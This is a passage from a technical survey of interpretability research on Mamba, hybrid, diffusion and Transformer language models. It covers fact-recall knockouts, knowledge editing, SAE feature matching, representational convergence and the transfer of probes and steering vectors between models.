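where J is the Jacobian of F with respect to s, b is an offset and β is a scaling factor. They averaged J and b over only five examples of each relation, then applied them to other subjects. Faithfulness is the share of facts for which this simple map still gives the right answer.

Faithfulness exceeded 50% for only 10 of 26 factual relations in Mamba and 11 in Pythia. Both models did badly on relations with many possible answers. The researchers had searched for the layer, rank and scaling that worked best, which favored the linear account.

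### Cutting the link between two tokens

Geva and colleagues prevented one token from attending to another to show how facts move through a Transformer. Mamba has no attention weights to set to zero. As Sen Sharma and colleagues explain, Mamba also applies a nonlinear function between the convolution and the recurrence, which makes it hard to calculate how much of an earlier token remains in a later one.

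They used a coarser test, replacing a token's input to the convolution and recurrence with an average over 10,000 Wikipedia tokens, for ten layers at a time. This hides the token from every later position, while Geva and colleagues' test hides it from just one. On 700 facts from six relations, hiding the tokens outside the subject in early-middle layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 50%. Hiding the subject hurt predictions in the very early layers, where the model has to combine the tokens of multi-token names, and in layers 43 to 48, where the recurrence passes information about the subject to later tokens. The test doesn't show whether that information goes straight to the final token or passes through other tokens first.

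Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, found a way to cut single links. It starts from the recurrence given earlier, hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ with output yₜ = Cₜhₜ. Writing out all the steps gives

yᵢ = Σⱼ Cᵢ(AᵢAᵢ₋₁…Aⱼ₊₁)Bⱼxⱼ

with the sum running over all tokens j up to i. The factor in front of xⱼ works like an attention weight from token i to token j. The knockout sets that factor to zero for one pair of tokens and leaves the rest alone.

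In the simplest case, the state is one number and the gates on three tokens are 1, 0.5 and 0.2. The state after the third token is then 0.4x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.2x₃. Cutting the link from the first token to the third reduces this to 0.4x₂ + 0.2x₃, while the state read at the second token is still 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂. The weights are even easier to identify in Mamba-2, a later version whose recurrence is mathematically a form of linear attention.

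This doesn't fully answer the objection about the nonlinear function. The convolution runs before the recurrence, so the inputs just after the subject may already contain some information about the subject, which the knockout doesn't remove. Endy and colleagues say their method cannot explain what the convolution and the gate do.

They tested 672 CounterFact facts that all the models in their main comparison got right, and cut links to the final token in nine layers at a time.

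| Source of the link to the final token | Mamba-1 | Mamba-2 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Large drop in later-middle layers | Large drop in later-middle layers | Large drop in later-middle layers |
| Relation | Drop in late layers, then a rise | Drop in late layers, then a rise | Large drop in early layers |
| First token of the prompt | Little effect | Little effect | Large drop |
| Final token itself | Drop in late layers, then a rise | Little effect | Little effect |

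The entries describe the probability of the right answer. Only the subject row is the same for all three, and Llama 3 and Mistral models showed that pattern too. Dependence on the first token appeared in nearly all the Transformers and in none of the Mamba models. It probably comes from softmax, which forces a head's attention weights to add up to one, so the weight tends to go to some fixed token when no token is useful.

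The relation row seems to conflict with the coarser test, in which hiding the relation from all later tokens hurt Mamba in early-middle layers. In those layers the relation may travel through intermediate tokens, and hiding it from only the final token would miss this.

When the researchers cut the final token's link to itself in the last nine layers of Mamba-1, the probability of the right answer rose to nearly 1, however low it had been before. They have no explanation for this. Until someone finds one, the late-layer effects in Mamba-1 are weak evidence about where information normally flows, because the cut seems to do more than remove information.

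Endy and colleagues also divided each layer's channels by how quickly their state decays. Cutting only the slowest third of channels between the subject and the final token did about as much damage as cutting all of them, while cutting the fastest third had almost no effect. This partly follows from the equation, since a state that decays within a few tokens can't carry a name to the end of a sentence. The result is still useful because a researcher can find the slow channels from the weights without running the model.

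### Steering Mamba at a bottleneck

Researchers had already steered Mamba by adding vectors to its activations. Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) instead multiplied some of the activations by a constant, aiming to improve the model on many tasks at once (*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*).

They first looked for a layer that limits the model's performance. Their main tool splits the weights into components that the model uses sparingly, then computes an entropy that measures how widely each layer's activity is spread over them. In the 24-layer Mamba-130M, the entropy was highest in layer 20, at 1.19, compared with an average of 1.04 in layers 0 to 18. Removing layer 20 also changed the model's output far more than removing layer 19 or 21.

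They chose the 668 of layer 20's 768 activation entries that varied most from text to text. They set each one to zero in turn and measured the model's accuracy at predicting the next token. Zeroing 435 of the entries lowered accuracy by at least 2%, and they multiplied these by 5. Zeroing another 155 changed accuracy by less than 2% in either direction, and they multiplied these by 2. They made all these choices on the Pile, a general text collection, and used the same settings for every benchmark.

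Mohan and colleagues report that steering seven state-space models gave an average improvement of 8.27% over the same models without steering, across six benchmarks covering question answering, instruction following and long contexts. They didn't compare their method with steering vectors or fine-tuning, so the figure doesn't show whether the extra effort would be better used on one of those.

The evidence for choosing layer 20 is also weaker than it looks. The paper's text reports a 17.5% gain for Mamba on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval. But in the paper's comparison of layers, Mamba scored 72.5% when steered at layer 20, the same as without steering. Steering other layers lowered the score to between 59% and 69%, and steering random entries of layer 20 lowered it to 67%. On RULER, a long-context benchmark, steering raised the average from 72.6% to 78.3% for Mamba-130M and from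 85.1% to 86.8% for Mamba-2.8B, so the larger model gained less.

Disturbing the selected entries, which make up 87% of the entries in the layer, made Mamba much worse at factual prompts. Its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts a text) rose from 40 to 231 on questions about capitals, while a comparable Transformer changed little. Mohan and colleagues take this as a sign that Mamba encodes facts in a few overlapping subspaces, but damage from disturbing so much of the layer is little evidence that the facts have a narrow location.

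They also trained a redesigned model, Stable-Mamba, from scratch. It did better still on long contexts, averaging 81.7% on RULER at the smallest size. The redesign changes seven things at once, including the recurrence, the output and the residual connections, and the researchers didn't test them separately. The improvement therefore doesn't confirm that layer 20 caused the original model's problems.

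### How hybrids divide the work

Hybrid models contain both attention and recurrent layers, so researchers can switch off one kind and see what the other still does. Zeng and colleagues did this with the lists of invented pairs described earlier. They wanted to know what the linear-attention layers contribute before layer 19, the ordinary attention layer where Qwen3.5-9B first finds the right value.

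Switching off linear attention in layers 16 to 18, just before the lookup, left the answers correct. But the share of layer 19's attention that went to the right entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06, and later attention layers retrieved the answer instead. The smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B has less of this redundancy, and its accuracy fell to 0.13.

Transplanting layer outputs between prompts gave a clearer result. The researchers took two prompts with the same list but different questions, one about banana and the other about ginger. They copied the output of layers 16 to 18 at the final token from the first prompt's run into the second's. In 99 of 100 such pairs, the model answered the first prompt's question instead of the second's. Copying the output of any other group of linear-attention layers had no effect.

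Layers 16 to 18 could have affected either the final token's query or the entries' keys. Zeng and colleagues recomputed layer 19's attention, taking either the query or the keys from a run without those layers. They measured selectivity, which is how much more attention the right entry gets than the others, on a logarithmic scale. Selectivity was 5.45 in the intact model, 4.80 with the altered keys and 1.36 with the altered query, so the linear-attention layers mostly shape the query.

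They next asked where those layers keep the information about which entry to find. They ran both prompts up to the next-to-last token, copied the recurrent state of layers 16 to 18 from the first prompt to the second, and then let the model read the second prompt's final token. This also redirected the answer in 99% of cases. Copying only the vector that enters those layers at the final token never redirected it. So the state already contains the target before the model reads the final token.

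Accuracy dropped to 0.01 without the first three linear-attention layers, but returned to 1.00 when the researchers replaced them with a fixed linear map applied to each token separately. Those layers mainly keep tokens recognizable for the lookup, though they also do other work, since the replacement raised perplexity on ordinary text from 10.6 to 44.7.

The query-building layers also work across recurrent designs. Qwen3.5 uses a form of linear attention called Gated DeltaNet, while Granite 4.0 uses Mamba-2. Besides the transplant from Qwen3.5-0.8B into Granite 4.0-1B described earlier, Zeng and colleagues tried the reverse transplant and a larger pair of models, again without changing the models' own weights.

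| Donor and receiver | Accuracy with no replacement | With the donor's layers |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0-1B into Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3.5-9B into Granite 4.0-7B | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| Granite 4.0-7B into Qwen3.5-9B | 0.35 | 0.46 |

The weakest result is in the last row. The researchers measured it right after layer 19, where the intact Qwen model scores 0.75, so that later layers couldn't make up for a failed transplant. Granite 4.0-7B spreads the task over two groups of recurrent layers with attention between them, and running the two groups in sequence without that attention recovered little.

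Larger Qwen models also spread the task across layers. In Qwen3.5-27B, no single group of layers could redirect the answer. Copying five groups together redirected it in 98% of cases, yet removing all five left accuracy at 100%. As with the attention heads that Wang and Veitch edited, a location can control the answer even when the model doesn't need that location.

In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) separated the two kinds of memory more directly. After a hybrid model read some text, they kept either attention's stored keys and values or the recurrent state, and reset the other before asking a question. They tested Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B, which runs attention and Mamba side by side in each layer.

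The models kept 64% to 98% of their accuracy at finding a value or a list item when they had only the attention memory. With only the recurrent state, their accuracy was zero, even for short lists. The opposite held for instructions about how to answer. When told to answer only in a certain language, the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal success with only the recurrent state and about 1% with only the attention memory. A model with only the attention memory could correctly name French as the requested language and still reply in English.

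Resetting half of a model's memory puts the model in an unnatural condition, which could explain some of these failures. Afendulev and colleagues therefore had each model read two texts with different dictionaries and language instructions, then combined the attention memory from the first with the recurrent state from the second. In at least 99% of cases, the model answered with the value from the first text in the language requested by the second. This is better evidence than the resets because both memories came from normal reading.

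The recurrent state holds some information about the words in a text. After a list containing "bed", "pillow" and "dream", a model with only the recurrent state tended to report that "sleep" had been on the list. After "sunflower" and "moonlight", it made the same mistake with "sunlight". It rarely did so when only one half of the compound had appeared, so the state seems to store the parts of words but not which parts belong together.

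This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that a recurrent state contains the target of a lookup, because the two experiments copied or removed different things. Zeng and colleagues copied the state after the model had read most of the question, and the copied state determined what attention retrieved. Afendulev and colleagues kept the state from before the question, and the model couldn't recover the list from it. Both results are consistent with attention storing the items and the recurrent layers keeping a summary of what to do with them. Neither study tested where a hybrid's weights store facts learned in training.

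### Does reading order cause the pattern?

Sen Sharma and colleagues suggested that Mamba and Transformers recall facts at the same token because both read from left to right. The last token of "Eiffel Tower" is the first point at which either model can recognize the subject. Any model that reads in this order might then recall facts at the subject's last token, whatever its architecture.

Masked diffusion models learn to fill in randomly masked tokens in text. To answer a prompt, they start with a row of masks and replace them over several steps, in any order. Every token can attend to tokens on both sides, so "Eiffel" can receive information from "Tower" and all the tokens after it.

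*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* compares LLaDA-8B with Llama 3 8B, and Dream-7B with Qwen2.5-7B. In all four models, tracing found an early site in the MLPs at the last subject token. LLaDA is more informative than Dream because its developers trained it from scratch as a diffusion model, whereas Dream started from Qwen2.5's weights and could have inherited the location.

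The diffusion models had weaker peaks, spread over more layers. Among the facts each model was most confident about, restoring the best single activation recovered 31.0% of the lost probability in LLaDA, compared with 85.9% in Llama 3. The figures were 52.6% for Dream and 77.0% for Qwen2.5. The gap remained when the researchers compared facts that both models in a pair answered with equal confidence.

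LLaDA shows the pattern without reading left to right, so left-to-right reading can't be the whole cause, though it may make the pattern sharper. Edits in a later version, LLaDA-1.5, fit this view. They succeeded in 95% of cases at the last subject token and 68% at the first, so the last token was better but no longer the only good choice.

The same study measured how well tracing predicts the best layers for editing. In LLaDA, the rank correlation between the tracing effect and edit success across layers was 0.98. In Dream it was 0.33, because edits kept working in later layers where the tracing effect had already faded. Dream thus resembles GPT-J, where ROME worked at nearly every layer. Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing predicts the best layer for each fact, whereas this correlation compares averages over many facts, so the high figure for LLaDA doesn't contradict their findings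 either.

### Longer answers

Diffusion models have an editing problem of their own that barely shows on single-token answers, where they did nearly as well as the Transformers. Almost every new answer in CounterFact is a single token, so the researchers built a second test with answers of one to four tokens and used MEMIT to make the edits. The table gives the percentage of edits that succeeded when the model wrote the answer itself.

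| Tokens in the answer | Llama 3 8B | LLaDA | LLaDA, corrected | Qwen2.5-7B | Dream | Dream, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 92 | – | 100 | 97 | – |
| 2 | 95 | 60 | 87 | 99 | 88 | 99 |
| 3 | 92 | 33 | 76 | 97 | 47 | 90 |
| 4 | 89 | 27 | 73 | 95 | 34 | 80 |

Suppose the edit should make Lionel Messi's team "Inter Miami". MEMIT searches for a value that produces both words while both are masked. When the model answers, it fills in one word first and then predicts the other from a half-filled prompt, which the search never included. In LLaDA, revealing one correct token made the model get the rest of the answer wrong in 33% to 53% of the cases that had worked with the whole answer masked.

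The correction includes half-filled answers in the search, revealing a random selection of tokens at each step. It leaves the edited layers and the formula for the weights unchanged. The same correction raised AlphaEdit's success on four-token answers in LLaDA from 34% to 91%. The editor had been changing the right location, and the failures came from how it prepared the new value.

### Keys that include the relation

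A left-to-right model processes "Eiffel Tower" before it reaches "is in the city of", so its key for the subject can't depend on a relation that comes later. Diffusion models don't have this restriction. In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) found that LLaDA mixes the subject and relation almost immediately.

Guo and colleagues corrupted prompts by masking the subject, then restored parts of the network at the subject's tokens. Restoring layers 0 to 8 recovered 94% of the lost probability. Restoring only the attention in layer 0 recovered 24%, restoring only the MLPs in layers 1 to 8 recovered 78%, and restoring both also recovered 94%. They then restricted what the subject's tokens could attend to in layer 0. The layer's attention kept 84% of its effect when those tokens could attend only to the relation, and 21% when they could attend only to each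 other. They conclude that layer 0 adds the wording of the relation to the subject's vector, and that the next MLPs use the combined vector as the key to look up the fact.

The 84% is a share of an effect that was only about a quarter of the total, so it isn't conclusive alone, but a separate experiment supports the same finding. The researchers used the vector at a subject's token to search a collection of short factual texts, with four relations for each subject. When they subtracted what layer 0 had added from the relation, the search still found the right subject every time but chose among its four relations at chance. When they substituted the contribution of another relation, the search shifted toward that relation.

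If the key contains the relation's wording, an edit made with one sentence should work less well for another. ROME's formula makes this measurable. For an edit with key k\*, a question with key k receives the fraction

α = k\*ᵀC⁻¹k / k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*

of the change. In the earlier two-dimensional example, where C is the identity and k\* is (1, 0), a question with the key (0.6, 0.8) gets 0.6 of it. In LLaDA, rewordings of an edited fact received 0.61 of the change on average. Questions that reversed the fact received 0.08, and prompts about other subjects 0.03.

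Multi-View Edit masks different parts of the relation, adds text around the statement, and averages the resulting keys. It then finds one value that works for all of them. It also edits in the reverse direction, with the new object visible and the subject masked. Guo and colleagues tested their editor on BAKE, a benchmark that includes reversed questions. The table shows the percentage of correct results.

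| Edit | LLaDA, reworded | LLaDA, reversed | Dream, reworded | Dream, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22.4 | – | 20.3 |
| One direction, no masking of the relation | 73.0 | 22.5 | 88.4 | 20.1 |
| Both directions, no masking of the relation | 65.5 | 42.0 | 87.5 | 73.0 |
| Both directions, with masking | 84.6 | 63.2 | 96.3 | 83.6 |

Standard editors generalize to many rewordings but not to reversed questions, though the paper's summary gives the impression that they barely generalize at all. On CounterFact, an adapted ROME edit scored 54% on rewordings in LLaDA and 72% in Dream, and Multi-View Edit raised these to 68% and 99%. On reversed questions, an ordinary edit gained nothing in either model. A diffusion model can represent the reversed question because it reads in both directions, but an editor still has to write the reversed fact separately.

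The gains were smaller when the models answered freely. Each model was tested on 2,272 questions that it had originally got completely wrong. After Multi-View Edit, LLaDA answered a reworded question fully correctly in 12.6% of cases and Dream in 20.2%. Some of the remaining failures came from answers that were several tokens long. When Guo and colleagues added the half-filled answers from the other study to their own method, LLaDA's score on reworded questions rose from 0.187 to 0.352. This score gives half credit for partly correct answers.

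## Do Transformers and Mamba learn the same features?

ROME and activation patching both work in Mamba, but the same method can work on two networks that represent text quite differently. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compares the representations by training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a Transformer and on Mamba and looking for features that respond to the same words.

### Finding each feature's closest partner

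Wang and colleagues compared Pythia-160M, a Transformer with 12 layers, with Mamba-130M, which has 24. The two models are otherwise well matched, with the same tokenizer, the same training data (the Pile), and residual streams of the same width (768 numbers). Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 features after every layer, which gave them about 295,000 features for Pythia and 590,000 for Mamba.

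They then ran both models on the same million tokens and recorded how strongly each feature responded to each token. If vᵢ lists the activations of Pythia feature i and wⱼ those of Mamba feature j, the score of feature i is

ρᵢ = maxⱼ corr(vᵢ, wⱼ)

where corr is the Pearson correlation and j runs over every feature in every Mamba layer. The score doesn't use the features' directions, so it doesn't matter that the two models have unrelated axes.

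The average score was 0.681, and more than a quarter of Pythia's features had a partner with a correlation above 0.95. The best of 590,000 candidates will correlate somewhat with almost anything, so Wang and colleagues repeated the search using a random SAE with the same number of features and sparsity, and got an average of about 0.2. Comparing single neurons instead of SAE features gave only 0.291.

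A score of 1 isn't a realistic upper limit either, because two SAEs trained on the same network don't find exactly the same features. Wang and colleagues measured this by matching Pythia's features with those of a second SAE trained on the same model. They also matched Pythia's features with those of another Pythia model, trained with a different random seed. The table shows the average scores, including those from three variations on the main test.

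| Test | Mamba | Another Pythia | Same Pythia, new SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 0.681 | 0.725 | 0.806 |
| Computer code as the text | 0.745 | 0.782 | 0.806 |
| SAEs that keep only the k largest entries | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.726 |
| Models with 2.8 billion parameters | 0.792 | 0.847 | 0.878 |

In the main test, retraining the SAE alone lowers the score by 0.194 from a perfect 1. Retraining Pythia lowers it by another 0.081, and switching to Mamba by another 0.044. Architecture accounts for about a seventh of the shortfall. The true share may be somewhat larger, because the search in Mamba had twice as many candidates as the one in the second Pythia.

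For more than 60% of features, the scores for Mamba and the second Pythia differed by less than 0.05, but some features had much worse matches in Mamba. Matching features tended to be at the same relative depth, so a feature from layer 4 of Pythia usually had its match near layer 8 of Mamba.

### Simple features match best

Feature pairs with correlations close to 1 mostly respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark, a digit or a word ending. Pairs that respond to a broader theme have lower correlations. A feature for the phrase "more or less" had a partner with a correlation of 0.830, while the correlation was 0.355 for a feature that responds to kinds of intellectual works, such as treatises and biographies. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the complexity of features from 1 to 4, and simpler features had closer matches in both Mamba and the second Pythia.

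A complex feature can score low even when its partner responds to the same words. Suppose two features are active on only the same two tokens of a long text, one with strengths 3 and 1 and the other with strengths 1 and 3. Their correlation is only about 0.6, because each responds more strongly to a different token. A low score therefore doesn't show that a concept is missing from the other model. Most features that scored below 0.2 had no recognizable meaning, and Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature that exists in only one architecture.

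The high scores also need care because both models receive the current token as input. A pair of features that detect commas is therefore weak evidence about what the models learned. A stricter baseline would be an SAE trained on a Mamba with random weights, whose activations also carry the current token. If comma features matched just as well there, the match would come from the input.

### Induction in Mamba

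Wang and colleagues also compared how the two architectures carry out induction, the kind of copying in the earlier "Harry Potter" example, where the model predicts B after A B … A. In a Transformer, two attention heads perform most of the computation. One copies information about "Harry" to the next position, "Potter". At the second "Harry", a head in a later layer attends to the token that came after the first "Harry" and copies "Potter" to the output.

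To find the equivalent in Mamba, the researchers used path patching, a form of activation patching in which the replaced activation can affect the output only along chosen paths. The replacement activations came from runs with a different B, except in one test that changed A instead. An earlier version of the paper, *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024), gives the effect sizes, each averaged over 128 random sequences.

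1. They replaced the recurrent state just before the second A, one layer at a time. Layer 17 lowered the model's score for B by 8 to 10 points, layer 20 lowered it by about 2 at most, and most other layers had little effect.
2. They replaced what enters the recurrence in layer 17, one token at a time. Replacing it at B did nothing. Replacing it at the token after B lowered the score by 9 to 17 points.
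3. They replaced what enters layer 17's convolution, which mixes each token with the three before it. Replacing the input at B lowered the score by 9 to 15 points. Replacing the input at A, this time from a run with a different A, lowered it by 8 to 11 points.

So the convolution combines A and B, and the recurrence stores the pair so that the model can retrieve it at the second A. Both architectures link a token to the one before it, then use the earlier token to look up the later one when the earlier token appears again. At this level of description they run the same algorithm, though the comparison is qualitative and covers one small Mamba model.

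Mamba differs in its timing, writing the pair into its state one token late, which the researchers call "off-by-one". The architecture doesn't require this delay, since the convolution at B already covers both A and B. The same delay appeared with sentences such as "Then, Brandon and Mark went to the hospital. Mark gave a computer to", where information about each name entered the state at the following token. Wang and colleagues don't know why it happens.

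If facts behave like these names, the knockout of Endy and colleagues does miss some information about the subject.

### The claim that 99.98% of features align

In September 2026, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues reported an even closer match in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*. They compared the middle layers of Mamba-130m and Pythia-70m over 10 million tokens of Wikipedia and concluded that 99.98% of Mamba's features align strongly with a feature in Pythia.

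They ignored how strongly a feature responds and counted it as active whenever its value was above zero. For each Mamba feature they found the Pythia feature with the highest Jaccard similarity:

J = (tokens where both are active) / (tokens where at least one is active)

The two features, one with strengths 3 and 1 and the other with strengths 1 and 3, would score a perfect 1 on this measure. In the actual data, the best scores ranged only from 0.234 to 0.411. Nagaraj and colleagues called a feature aligned if its score was above 0.35, and 12,285 of the 12,288 features passed.

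They chose the cutoff after looking at this range, so calling a feature near the "upper alignment boundary" just means that its score is near the highest they observed. That score is not high, since even in the best pair, only 41% of the tokens that activate either feature activate both. If the two features are active equally often, each fails to activate on about 42% of the tokens that activate the other.

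The study has no chance baseline, as its authors acknowledge, and the Jaccard similarity expected by chance depends heavily on how often features are active. For two unrelated features that are each active on 1% of tokens, it is about 0.005. If each is active on half the tokens, the expected similarity is 0.33, nearly at the cutoff. If Mamba's features were each active on 40% of tokens, a Pythia feature that was always on would score 0.4 with all of them.

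No pair here reached a Jaccard similarity of even 0.42, which is suspiciously low. Wang and colleagues found many near-perfect partners for features that detect a single token, and such pairs should score close to 1. The SAEs or the zero threshold may be distorting the comparison. With a threshold of zero, a feature that is barely active on thousands of irrelevant tokens counts as fully active on all of them.

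Pythia's SAE was also larger than Mamba's. Its 32,768 features gave each Mamba feature many candidates to match, which raises the best score. The study's other main claim is that Mamba's limited memory forces it to combine unrelated bits of formatting. The evidence is one Mamba feature that responds to web address slashes, hyphens and capitals in foreign words, while the matching Pythia feature responds only to the line break after a time in a table. Mamba's smaller SAE could produce the same mixture, because it may have had to merge several concepts into one feature. Nagaraj and colleagues present the memory explanation only as a hypothesis.

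Pythia-70m is narrower than Mamba-130m and has 6 layers instead of 24. The study has no second Pythia or second SAE for comparison, so it can't separate the effect of architecture from the effects of size and random seed. Wang and colleagues' experiment is much better evidence that the two architectures share features.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) offers a general reason to expect such similarities. It proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, with training data as the shadows on the wall.

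One argument is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves less room for differences. Another is that larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation. Huh and colleagues also work out an idealized case, in which a network learns to tell events that occur together from random pairs. If f(a) is its vector for event a, training leads to

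f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant

The right-hand side depends only on how often events occur together in the world. A network trained on pictures and one trained on text would therefore learn the same similarities if both kinds of data preserved all the information about the events. Real data lose some of that information. Huh and colleagues, for example, ask how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

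Their main experiment used 1,024 Wikipedia images with captions. Vision models processed the images, language models processed the captions, and they checked whether both placed the same items close together. Better language models matched the vision models more closely. The highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, and the researchers leave open whether that is strong or weak.

### Two ways to measure similarity

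The 0.16 is a nearest-neighbor overlap. For each of n items, one finds the k items closest to it in model A and in model B, and calculates the share they have in common:

overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

With k = 10, a score of 0.16 means the two models share an average of 1.6 of an item's ten nearest neighbors. The score expected by chance is about 0.01.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the whole arrangement. Let K_A hold the dot products between all pairs of items in model A, after subtracting the average vector, and K_B the same for model B. Then

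CKA = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ ‖K_B‖)

where ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ multiplies the matrices entry by entry and adds up the results. Rotating or rescaling either model's vectors changes nothing, so models with different axes and widths can be compared.

The two measures can give nearly opposite results. Suppose model A places six items on a line at 0, 1, 10, 11, 30 and 31, and model B places the same items at 0, 1, 30, 31, 10 and 11. Each item has the same nearest neighbor in both models, so the overlap with k = 1 is 1. But the second and third pairs have swapped places, so CKA is only about 0.02.

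### How much of the convergence comes from the measurement?

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that CKA rises with model size even for unrelated representations. The CKA expected by chance grows with the ratio of a model's width to the number of items, and some models in this experiment had eight times as many dimensions as items. Researchers also usually report the best-matching pair of layers, which favors deeper models because they have more pairs to choose from.

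Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling which caption goes with which image and repeating the entire search for the best pair of layers. They set a threshold c that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceed, and replaced each measured score s with (s − c)/(1 − c), or zero if that is negative. For example, a CKA of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17. After this correction, the correlation between CKA and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are neighbors, but not on the overall arrangement.

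In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) questioned the neighbor result too. Among only 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbors may not be very similar to it. When the researchers searched 15 million items, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap stayed stable when they increased the number of neighbors in proportion to the collection, so the models share broad categories but not fine distinctions. Recent language models also did not follow the original trend when the researchers measured ability with reasoning and knowledge tests.

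Two later papers disagree about whether models converge only on local neighborhoods. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared the shortest network of links that connects all the items in each model. Agreement on these links also increased with model size after correction, which suggested convergence beyond local neighborhoods. Agreement on distances was much weaker. But *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that about 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbor, so the new measure mostly repeats the old one.

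Shi and colleagues also found that correcting CKA by subtracting the chance level can remove or reverse a real trend, because searching for the best layers raises that level by different amounts in different models. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend in CKA with language model size kept its direction after correction. It is therefore still an open question whether overall arrangements converge.

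Most of this dispute is about images and text, which is a harder case than two language models. In tests by Koepke and colleagues, pairs of models trained on the same kind of data still overlapped by 0.35 to 0.62, even in the large collections. Pythia and Mamba learned from the same text, split into the same tokens, so explaining their similarity doesn't require assuming a shared model of reality.

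### Why matching features may not be interchangeable

Correlation shows when two features are active but not what later layers do with them. Both models could have a feature for "more or less" that one uses to predict the next word and the other hardly uses. Testing this would require removing the feature from each model and comparing how their predictions change. Wang and colleagues intervened on parts of Mamba's induction circuit, but not on the matched pairs of features. Koepke and colleagues also cite work in which networks behave alike although their internal representations don't match, so similar behavior doesn't prove that two models have learned the same features.

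Moving a feature between models is harder still. Matched features are directions in unrelated spaces, and their correlation does not provide a map between them. An experimenter could find the Mamba feature that matches a Pythia feature and switch it on, but this would transfer nothing because Mamba already had that feature.

Model stitching, which Huh and colleagues describe, is closer to a real transfer. It joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a trained affine map and tests whether the combination still performs well. Even a good map may not be enough between a Transformer and Mamba, because the two models can hold the same information at different tokens. In the induction example, the Transformer links "Harry" to "Potter" at "Potter", while Mamba's state receives the pair one token later.

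## Carrying a probe or steering vector from one model to another

To move a probe or steering vector between two models, a researcher needs a map from one activation space to the other, and the usual choice is an affine map. The researcher runs the same texts through models A and B, records an activation from each model for every text, and looks for a matrix M and an offset b such that

h_B ≈ M h_A + b

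Ridge regression finds them by minimizing

Σ ‖h_B − M h_A − b‖² + β‖M‖²

where the sum runs over the texts. M has millions of entries, often far more than the texts can determine, and the penalty β keeps the undetermined ones small. The texts need no labels. In the main experiment below they are ordinary Wikipedia sentences that have nothing to do with the concept to be transferred.

### Steering vectors and probes need different maps

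A steering vector is a displacement. If A's activation moves from h_A to h_A + δ, the corresponding activation in B moves by

M(h_A + δ) + b − (M h_A + b) = Mδ

so the steering vector for B is Mδ, and the offset cancels.

A probe w is a way of scoring activations, and A's probe can score an activation from B only after a second map translates it back into A's space. If this reverse map is h_A ≈ N h_B + c, then

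w·h_A ≈ (Nᵀw)·h_B + w·c

The probe for B is therefore Nᵀw, the transpose of the reverse map applied to w. The constant w·c shifts every score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which texts score highest.

Suppose the map from A to B is M = diag(2, 0.5) with no offset, so it doubles the first coordinate and halves the second. The reverse map is N = diag(0.5, 2). The steering vector (1, 1) becomes (2, 0.5), while the probe (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 2). A text with activation (3, 4) in A has a probe score of 3 + 4 = 7. Its activation in B is (6, 2), and the new probe's score is 0.5 × 6 + 2 × 2, which is also 7.

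Mapping the probe forward like a steering vector would give (2, 0.5) and a score of 13. This mistake can also reverse the ranking of two texts. A second text at (4, 2) scores 6 in A, below the first text's 7, but the wrongly mapped probe gives it 16.5 in B, above the first text's 13.

If M is a rotation, its inverse is its transpose, and the two rules produce the same vector. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used both rules in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models with Model Stitching* and trained the forward and reverse maps together so that each would undo the other. Sadeghi and Becker adopted the rules but fitted the two maps separately.

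### Three models and two concepts

Chen and colleagues had tested probes on some pairs of models and steering vectors on others, so we can't compare how well the two transfer. Sadeghi and Becker tested both on the same pairs, using Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Their two main concepts were truthfulness, with true and false answers from the TruthfulQA benchmark, and sentiment, with positive and negative Yelp reviews. The three models form six ordered pairs, so testing two concepts on each pair gave twelve transfers in all.

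They first had to decide which direction to carry. Within each model they compared a range of directions

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where Δμ is the mean difference and Σ describes how activations scatter within each group of texts. A small λ corrects strongly for the scatter, and a very large λ leaves the mean difference itself. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, which is the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it (0.5 is chance). As the background section described, these were not the best directions for steering. For truthfulness, the best probe changed the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did, at the same side effect on unrelated text. For sentiment the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, but a direction between the two steered better than either.

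In Gemma, an extreme case, the mean difference barely works as a probe (AUROC 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment), but it still steers the model.

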